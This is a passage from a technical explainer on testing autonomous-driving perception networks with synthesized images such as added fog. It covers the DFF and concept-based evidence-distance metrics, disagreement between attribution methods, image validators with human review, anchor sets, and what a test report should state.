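In the last column, the network uses the same parts of the road, but the pixels must change twice as much to change the output. DFF counts this as a mismatch too. For the drivable-area network in the follow-up, DFF mostly reflected such differences in size. A tester who only wants to know whether the network uses different parts of the image can first scale both maps to the same total.

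The first study instead searched for a small set of pixels to cover and fill in with plausible content. Its DFF values are often above 0.5, while those in the follow-up are around 0.0001, so the two scales are not comparable.

### Grouping the evidence by scene concept

An engineer can't tell from a high DFF what to fix, so *C-DFF* groups the evidence by what it falls on. A separate segmentation network labels each grid cell as one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky. The importance of a class is the average evidence over its cells, and the concept distance is the mean squared difference between the importances in the two images. In the four-cell example, when the evidence moves, the sky's importance rises from 0 to 0.04 and the road's falls from 0.06 to 0.02.

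*C-DFF* compared KITTI photographs with their computer-rendered copies in Virtual KITTI 2. For the steering network, terrain, walls and sky gained the most importance in the rendered images, and traffic signs lost the most. The steering maps are questionable, even though the gain for sky resembles the streak in the sky. In a check of 50 steering searches, the median search ended 0.404 from its target, against a tolerance of 0.08. The searches for the drivable-area and lane-line networks ended within 0.01 of their targets. In the follow-up, which used different synthesized images, the average gain for sky was small enough to be due to chance, and terrain lost importance.

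The classes are also coarse. Lane lines count as road, so the concept distance would miss a shift from the lines to a patch of asphalt. Small objects can be missed entirely because each cell takes its label from a single point. With 16 columns across a frame 1,248 pixels wide, the points are 78 pixels apart, so the chance that one lands on a pedestrian 17 pixels wide is only about 22%. If none does, the evidence on her counts toward whatever is behind her.

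### 2,126 pairs and three networks

The first study matched 2,126 KITTI photographs with their Virtual KITTI 2 copies and tested a network that predicts steering angle and the parts of another network, YOLOP, that mark drivable road and lane lines. If equal outputs implied equal evidence, DFF would fall as output agreement rose, and the rank correlation between them would be close to −1. The correlation was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable road and 0.13 for lane lines.

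These correlations are imprecise. The interval for steering runs from −0.40 to −0.01, about as wide as 100 independent pairs would give, although the study set aside 425 pairs for evaluation. A weak correlation could also mean that the network often reaches the same output from different evidence, or that the maps are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

The study's clearest example of better outputs with worse evidence comes from a single pair. Safaei and colleagues adjusted a generator to improve output agreement for the drivable-area network. Disagreement between the outputs fell by 74%, from 0.0172 to 0.0044, but DFF rose by 16%, from 0.541 to 0.630. When they also adjusted the generator to reduce DFF, it still rose from 0.541 to 0.577. The pair may not be typical, because its DFF for the steering network was 0.361 before any adjustment, while 95% of the pairs used for calibration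 were below 0.087.

Over the whole evaluation set, adjusting the generator to reduce DFF lowered DFF by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. It also improved output agreement for all three networks.

Neither study reports the DFF between two real photographs of the same scene, so it is unclear how low a DFF a good generator could achieve. The first study recommends setting the pass mark from real pairs, but its experiments use the 90th or 95th percentile of the real-synthesized pairs. Passing this test means only that a pair is no worse than most of the others. An earlier comparison of attention maps, *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023), included a second set of real images.

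### Ten generators and 96 pairs

For the follow-up, Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion generators to reproduce the Virtual KITTI image that matches a given KITTI photograph. The baseline had no other training objective. The other nine were also rewarded for output agreement, low DFF or a low concept distance, in each case for one of the three networks. Each generator then produced a counterpart for each of the same 96 KITTI photographs.

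Ten generators, 96 photographs and three networks gave 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (14.8%), apparent fidelity was high but the evidence did not match. Apparent fidelity combines the rank for output agreement with the rank for similarity to the Virtual KITTI image. The evidence rank is the worse of the DFF and concept distance ranks.

A rule based on ranks will flag cases even if all the generators are excellent. Suppose it flags every case that is in the better half for apparent fidelity and the worst quarter for evidence. If the two rankings are unrelated, it will flag 12.5% of cases, however small the differences in evidence are. Safaei and colleagues estimated the corresponding figure for their own rule by shuffling the ranks, and got 13.5%, or about 389 cases. Their rule actually flagged 426 cases (14.8%), and the excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. The flagged cases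 are a useful list of images to inspect, but they don't show that 14.8% of synthesized images mislead the network.

The correlations between output agreement and DFF were again weak, at 0.22 for steering, which had changed sign since the first study, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 pairs from two other scenes, all three were between −0.08 and 0. DFF was also only weakly related to LPIPS and to distances between the network's internal features, so none of these measures can replace it, though they are easier to compute.

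Similarity to the target image did not predict output agreement either, as four of the ten generators illustrate:

| What the generator learned to match | SSIM with the target | Steering agreement | Drivable-area agreement | Lane-line agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target image only (baseline) | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Also the steering evidence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Also the drivable-area evidence | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
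| Also the lane-line evidence | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The generator in the second row reproduced its targets very poorly but had the highest drivable-area and lane-line agreement of all ten. Its steering agreement was the lowest, although it was trained for steering.

The target was a computer rendering, so SSIM measures how well the generator copied the rendering, and a real photograph might score badly too. Output agreement compares the generated image with the real photograph. The two scores therefore do not show that an unrealistic image can work better than a realistic one. Safaei and colleagues class this generator as a visual failure, but their rule for doing so also relies on similarity to the rendering.

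The same generator's DFF for the lane-line network was 47% higher than the baseline's, even though the network's outputs on its images agreed better with those on the photographs. This may be because the lane-line and drivable-area networks predict a road in the lower middle of almost any frame, and so mark roughly the right area even in a badly distorted image. A tester could check this guess by running the networks on images with no road.

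In the follow-up, training generators to reduce DFF did not significantly improve DFF or the concept distance over the baseline, unlike in the first study. The largest average improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and 96 pairs could have been too few to detect a somewhat larger one. The first study used a small additional network only to choose settings such as the random seed, contrast and blur, whereas the follow-up retrained much of the generator. The follow-up also used different pairs and a different search for the evidence, so it is unclear which change explains the different results.

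### A network that reads a patch in the corner

To test whether DFF rises when the network relies on different evidence, Safaei and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They added a small patch to the top left corner of each image. For one copy of the steering network, the patch's brightness encoded the steering angle, and the network learned to use the patch and ignore the road. Another copy was given the same kind of images with a patch that carried no information, so it had to keep using the road.

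In 60 new images, the patch encoded the original network's own prediction. The patch-reading and road-reading copies then agreed equally well with the original (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so output agreement could not distinguish them. DFF did distinguish them, as its value between the original and the patch-reading copy was 2.1 times that between the original and the road-reading copy.

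This is good evidence that DFF is more than noise, at least for steering. But the experiment compared two networks on the same image, whereas a tester compares one network on two images. The researchers could not build an equivalent case for the drivable-area and lane-line networks.

The experiment also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch covered 4.9% of the image and received about 17% of the evidence, 3.5 times its proportional share. The other 83% was spread over parts of the image that this copy had learned to ignore. A map that places some evidence in the sky therefore doesn't show that the network relies on the sky.

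Part of the map may not depend on what the network has learned. When Safaei and colleagues replaced all the steering network's weights with random ones, the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals.

### Explanation methods disagree

DFF depends on the method that produces the maps. Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler method, which uses the gradient to measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. They ranked the same 600 generated images by evidence distance under each method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 for drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. Restarting the original search from slightly different images gave similar steering maps, so an unstable search probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

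Such conflicts are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods and found that they often contradict each other, and 84% of the practitioners interviewed for it had encountered such contradictions in their work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so they needn't agree. Here, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the search looks for a change big enough to move the output by 0.1. The low correlation for steering means that a tester who picks out the worst steering images by DFF would pick mostly different ones with another reasonable method, but it doesn't show which method is wrong.

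Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that looking for the smallest change is mathematically the same task as making an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed explaining decisions by the smallest change that would reverse them, had already acknowledged the overlap. The result is easy to understand for a loan application, where the change might be a higher income, but a change to individual pixels has no such meaning. The map may therefore show where the network is easiest to fool instead of what it normally uses. Penalizing speckled changes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and adding up the changes under the label "sky" doesn't explain the network's decision.

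A tester can check an attribution map by covering the pixels it highlights and seeing whether the network's output changes. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, did this for segmentation networks on everyday photographs. Maps made by covering one region at a time were best at finding the pixels that affected the output. Gradient maps were more stable under small changes to the image, but covering the pixels they highlighted had less effect, a trade-off that looking at the maps would not have revealed.

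### Changing the scene directly

Another way to avoid relying on a map is to change one part of the scene and run the network again. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded whether PlanT 2.0 changed its planned speed or path by more than its usual noise. They then checked whether the planner's attention weights, which many researchers read as a sign of importance, picked out the same objects. The best attention-based method found the relevant object 98.3% of the time on straight single-lane roads with one such object, but found only 48.6% of the relevant objects on straight multi-lane roads with two.

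Removing an object is easy in a simulator but hard in a photograph. For paired images, the tester can instead use a method from *SIM2REALVIZ* (2021), which was developed for a network that estimates a robot's position. The method pastes patches of the simulated image into the real one and records where the network's performance changes. In the steering example, the tester could replace the sky in the photograph with the synthesized sky. If the angle changes, the cause could be something in the synthesized sky or the pasted edge, so the tester should also paste in the sky from a second real photograph for comparison.

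It is also not yet known how often a mismatch in evidence leads to a wrong test result. Safaei and colleagues didn't check in either study whether images with a high DFF produce more false failures or hide more real faults. This gap is common in the field. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as image similarity together with driving behavior. They note that even reporting both doesn't establish that a difference in the images caused a difference in the test result.

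### Fog edits without a real counterpart

All the DFF results come from five short KITTI drives and their copies, and none tests added fog. DFF also needs a real counterpart, which an image with added fog usually lacks. The clear source image is a poor substitute because real fog hides distant lane markings. A steering network should therefore rely more on the near ones, so a high DFF could be correct. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues themselves caution against requiring a close match to the original frame when a tester has deliberately changed the weather.

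DFF applies directly when the generator processes a clear photograph without adding fog. The search takes about one second per image and network on a single graphics processor, which is fast enough for thousands of images.

If the detector misses the woman at the curb in a foggy image, the tester could reverse the search and look for a small change that makes the detector find her. A change that restores contrast around her would be consistent with the fog causing the failure, while a change to a streak in the sky would suggest that the generator caused it. Because the maps are so blurred, the tester should check any suspicion by generating the fog again with a different random seed, pasting the new sky over the old one, and rerunning the detector.

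## Deciding which images to keep and how to report the result

No single check can establish that a foggy image is a fair test, but a tester can combine several. The steps below put most of the checks that take little effort first, so people need to look at only some of the images.

| Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Some discussion | Conditions that nobody thought of |
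| 2. Compare generators by their image sets | Thousands of synthesized images and enough real fog photographs | A small share of broken images |
| 3. Check that labeled objects survive | One or two network runs per image | Objects that the checking network overlooks or imagines |
| 4. Score each image | Labeled examples for setting the cutoff | Ordinary-looking images with the wrong content |
| 5. Ask people about uncertain images | Several answers per image | Images with a confident but wrong score |
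| 6. Compare outputs on an anchor set | Real photographs of the same scenes | Differences that arise only in other scenes |
| 7. Have people review the failures | Several answers per failure | Artifacts too faint to see |

An anchor set is a small collection of paired images on which the tester can compare the network's outputs directly. Steps 3 to 5 together act as a filter, and the tester should set its cutoffs before running the network under test, because adjusting them afterward can make the network look better or worse.

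### Stating the claim

To show that the detector has a fault in fog, the tester needs only a few confirmed failures, so it does little harm if the filter discards some good images. To claim that the detector misses 4% of visible pedestrians in fog, the tester also needs the remaining images to be as difficult as real fog images. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their 2026 review of 235 studies, similarly argue that testers need different evidence for finding failures, comparing versions of a system, deciding whether it passes and estimating its risk on the road.

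The claim should also specify the conditions it covers. For the woman at the curb, the claim might be that in fog with a visibility of 50 to 200 meters, the detector finds every pedestrian within 40 meters whom people can see in the camera image. The detector's result on an image with denser fog then doesn't count for or against the claim.

Finally, altering an image must not change the correct output. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested lane-keeping networks on altered simulator images. They left out changes such as turning a sunny road snowy, because a slippery road can require a different steering angle even if its shape is unchanged.

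### Choosing a generator without counting failures

Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of altering an image with diffusion models. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a written request. Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The third method follows inpainting with a refinement step that reworks the whole image, guided by the edges in the original.

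People rated the refined images as the most realistic and the instruction-edited ones as the least, but instruction editing caused the most driving failures. A tester who picked the generator that exposed the most failures would therefore have picked the least realistic one. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the instruction-edited images may have misled the networks because they were less realistic, and note that these images were also further from the training data.

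Inpainting protects the label, but it is awkward for fog. If the tester protects the pedestrian's pixels, the pedestrian will certainly remain in the image but will appear in clear air while everything around her is foggy.

### Checking that the road or the pedestrian survived

To reject images in which the road had changed, Baresi and colleagues compared the source and follow-up images using the road-only segmentation score that Lambertenghi and Stocco had tested. They discarded any image that scored below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a check needs no human labels once the cutoff is fixed.

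The validator was tested on 108 image pairs, half of which it had accepted. People judged whether both images in a pair showed the same road, and for 87 pairs at least two thirds of them agreed.

| Validator's decision | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report 3% false positives, which is three out of all 87 pairs. The false-positive rate is usually defined as the share of invalid images that a validator accepts. Here that is three out of 23, or 13%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 32%. The validator also rejected 16 of the 64 valid pairs, or 25%.

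Even the 13% depends on the choice of pairs. Because half of the sample came from rejected images, it contained far more invalid images than a good generator would produce. The error rates within each group are more informative, with 6% of the accepted pairs invalid and 44% of the rejected pairs valid. Suppose both rates held for a generator whose images the validator accepts 95% of the time. In every 100 images, the validator would accept about 5.6 invalid ones and reject 2.8, so it would miss two thirds of the invalid images.

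A road check is suitable for lane keeping but would not detect a missing pedestrian, which requires a check on the labeled object itself. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generate test images from captions and keep an image only if an object detector finds the object named in the label. One image their detector rejected shows a dragonfly that is hard to see against a turtle. If a person can still make out the dragonfly, the image is a valid but difficult test.

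*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) uses a similar rule when testing systems in which several vehicles share what their sensors detect. Its test generator discards a scene and tries again if none of the vehicles' own perception models finds an object that the generator inserted or moved. This removes badly inserted objects, but also well-inserted ones that are hard to detect.

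Such a check can also let invalid images through, and later steps can make this worse. From the images that pass, Sivakumar and colleagues select those on which a classifier does worst. If the object is missing but the detector wrongly reports it, the classifier will probably do badly, so the selection favors the detector's mistakes. They report that classification accuracy fell by about 45%, and some of that drop could come from images missing their object.

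For the foggy street, it would be safer to use a detector unrelated to the network under test and to run it on an enlarged crop around the pedestrian's original position. If the detector finds nobody, a person should look at the crop before the tester rejects the image.

### A limit based on what people recognize

How much may an image change before a failure stops being the network's fault? Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit where human recognition begins to suffer. They measure visual change as

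Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original image's information survives in the altered one. If the change is invisible or improves the image, Δ is 0.

About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. Five people judged each image. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δ and found the value at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For artificial frost, this value was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. A network meets their requirement if its accuracy does not drop on images with Δ up to that value. None of the 13 networks they tested met it with 95% confidence.

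The human data require fairly little viewing time. Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 answers for each kind of alteration, which took about 1,000 seconds of viewing. But the limits apply only to similar images. They say a tester could reuse a limit for road scenes from the same area if the cameras have the same resolution and image quality.

The method is less suitable for generated fog because VIF was designed for changes such as blur, noise and lower contrast. A generator that redraws the leaves on a tree may produce a large Δ unrelated to the pedestrian, whereas erasing a distant pedestrian may hardly change Δ. The limit also describes average recognition, so some images below it may be unrecognizable.

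### Combining scores and asking people about the rest

Ghobari and colleagues tested how well VIF and 12 other scores indicate whether an altered image is valid. VIF's correlation with validity was 0.70 on photographs of power-grid equipment with synthetic weather, but 0.15 on altered CIFAR-10 images. The autoencoder's reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.02 on the power-grid images, which they attribute to not having adapted the autoencoder's design to those images.

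Their validator, HiL-TV, therefore uses all 13 scores as inputs to a small classifier. It works in a loop:

1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid, and the classifier learns from these.
2. The classifier decides every remaining pair for which its confidence is above a chosen level.
3. A person labels a random batch of the pairs that are left.
4. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and the loop repeats until no pairs are left.

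The published accuracy includes the human labels as correct decisions. The last column below excludes them to show the classifier's own error rate.

| Images | Labeled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the classifier's own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

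For the 6,493 power-grid images, 19.5% is about 1,270 labels. A tester will probably get somewhat worse results, because these are the best of 720 configurations for each collection, and Ghobari and colleagues simulated the human answers by looking up the known label. They had also dropped the power-grid images that people would find hardest to judge, those on which their two labelers disagreed (about 13% of the total, with a kappa of 0.69).

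The labelers gave a single verdict covering both missing equipment and unnatural lighting. A tester of driving images should ask about the two separately. People should also check a random sample of the images the classifier confidently accepted. If they find no invalid images among 200, the error rate for that group is probably below 1.5%.

### What only an anchor set can reveal

A filter can remove false alarms, but it cannot reveal real faults that the synthesized images do not expose. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this second problem false confidence and recommend reporting how often each problem occurs.

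The tester needs the anchor set for this. Its synthesized images should go through the same filter as the rest, since the tester wants to know about the images that pass. Suppose the detector fails on 50 of the images that pass, and also fails on the real photographs paired with 40 of those 50. Then 80% of the failures recur, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The tester should compare this rate with how often failures recur between two real photographs of the same scene.

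If the detector fails on 5% of the images, the tester needs an anchor set of about 1,000 pairs to get fifty failures, and few testers will have that many for fog. With ten failures, of which eight recur, the interval would run from 49% to 94%.

### How a filter changes the share of false failures

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 foggy images, 100 are invalid. The detector fails on 60% of the invalid images and 4% of the valid ones. The filter rejects 80% of the invalid images and 5% of the valid ones.

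| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 900 | 100 |
| Failures without the filter | 36 | 60 |
| Images left after filtering | 855 | 20 |
| Failures left after filtering | 34.2 | 12 |

The filter discards only 125 images, but it reduces the share of failures that are false from 62.5% (60 of 96) to 26% (12 of about 46).

The calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to reject a valid image if the detector fails on it. That is optimistic, because dense fog and low contrast can make both detector failure and rejection by the filter more likely. In the next table, the filter still rejects 45 valid images and 80 invalid ones, but the detector fails on more of the rejected valid images.

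| Real failures that the filter rejects | Real failures left | False failures left | False share | Apparent failure rate on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 of 36 (no preference) | 34.2 | 12 | 26% | 4.0% |
| 18 of 36 | 18 | 12 | 40% | 2.1% |
| 27 of 36 | 9 | 12 | 57% | 1.1% |
| All 36 | 0 | 12 | 100% | 0% |

In every row, the filter wrongly accepts 20% of invalid images and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. A tester therefore cannot judge from these two rates whether the filter is useful for testing this detector. In the third row, the false share is nearly as high as with no filter, and the detector appears to fail about a quarter as often as it really does.

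The false share also depends on how often the detector fails on the invalid images that remain. If it failed on all 20 of them instead of 12, the false share in the first row would rise from 26% to 37%.

### A filter that improves training may still be bad for testing

*Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang, 2025) presents ADGVE, a filter for generated driving videos. It combines detected objects, their motion, lane violations and a vision-language model's answers into one score from 0 to 1. Roughly half of the clips score above 0.2, the threshold for passing.

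To see whether the filter was useful, they trained detectors with and without it. A detector trained only on real KITTI images had an average precision of 42.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding unfiltered generated clips to its training data lowered this to 39.4, while adding the same number of frames from filtered clips raised it to 44.5. This is good evidence that the filter removes clips that harm training, although the comparison covers only one detector and does not measure variation between training runs.

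A benefit in training does not show that the filter is suitable for choosing test images. Training might benefit even if the filter discarded every clip with a barely visible pedestrian, but a tester would want to keep those clips. ADGVE's scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human quality ratings, so a tester could not use them in place of a person's judgment of a single clip. Xiang and colleagues would have to run a fixed detector on the accepted and rejected clips and have people examine its failures in both groups to judge whether the filter works for testing.

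### Reviewing the failures, including the rejected ones

After filtering, people should look at every image on which the network still fails. Suppose reviewers correctly discard 90% of the invalid images and wrongly discard 5% of the valid ones. Of the 46 failures in the first case, about 34 would remain, and one of those would be false. With five answers per image, reviewing the 46 failures takes 230 answers, compared with 5,000 for rating all 1,000 images.

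Reviewers who know that the network failed on an image may look harder for something wrong with it. The tester can avoid this by mixing in images on which the network succeeded and not saying which are which. The tester also needs reviewers' judgments of some of those successes to estimate how many valid images the test contained.

Evidence from language models suggests that this review is worth the effort. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent failures, of which 62% on average were real. False reports most often came from a faulty change to the input. The sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real failures among all those reported may differ.

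The tester should also run the network on the rejected images and review the failures to see whether the filter is discarding difficult but valid tests. Reviewers would find about two valid images among 50 rejected failures in the first row of the last table, and 27 among 75 in the third row. Running the network on 125 more images takes very little compute. *TestifAI* takes a related approach, using a quality threshold to separate errors under plausible conditions from those that invalid inputs may have caused.

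### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret a failure count without knowing how the tester arrived at it. The report should give:

- the real images in the reference set, and whether the tester also used any of them to train the generator or choose a cutoff
- the feature network, the layer and the resizing method
- the number of images at each step and the number of source images, because 1,000 follow-up images made from 50 photographs are not 1,000 independent tests
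- every cutoff, and how and when the tester chose it
- the share of images that each check rejected, separately for light and dense fog
- the number of raters, the question they answered, how well they agreed, and what happened to images on which they disagreed
- the version of the network under test, its input size, and the weather, distances and road types that the images cover

The share of rejected images needs to be broken down by fog density, because a filter that discards 2% of light-fog images and 40% of dense-fog ones changes which conditions the test covers. An overall rejection rate of 10% would not show that most of the remaining images have light fog.

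In the example, the main result could read: "From 1,000 source photographs we made 1,000 foggy images and rejected 125. The detector missed a pedestrian in 46 of the remaining 875, and reviewers judged 34 of those 46 images valid. In the anchor set, 40 of 50 such failures also occurred in the real foggy photograph." If the anchor scenes resemble the others, a reader can estimate that 23 to 30 of the 34 failures would recur in real fog.

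Few published studies combine evidence in this way. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measures used in 235 studies into four families: what the sensors and perception networks register, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sixty-one studies reported measures from more than one family, but only nine covered at least three, and three covered all four. Another 23 reported no measures.

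Many of the 235 studies concern traffic behavior or vehicle motion, so they had no reason to measure image realism. But 107 compared sensor or perception data, while only 18 reported FID or a related metric and 21 used any human or qualitative assessment. Lambertenghi and colleagues found no public code, data or other test material for 188 of the studies (80%), so readers of those studies can't inspect the rejected images or try another cutoff.
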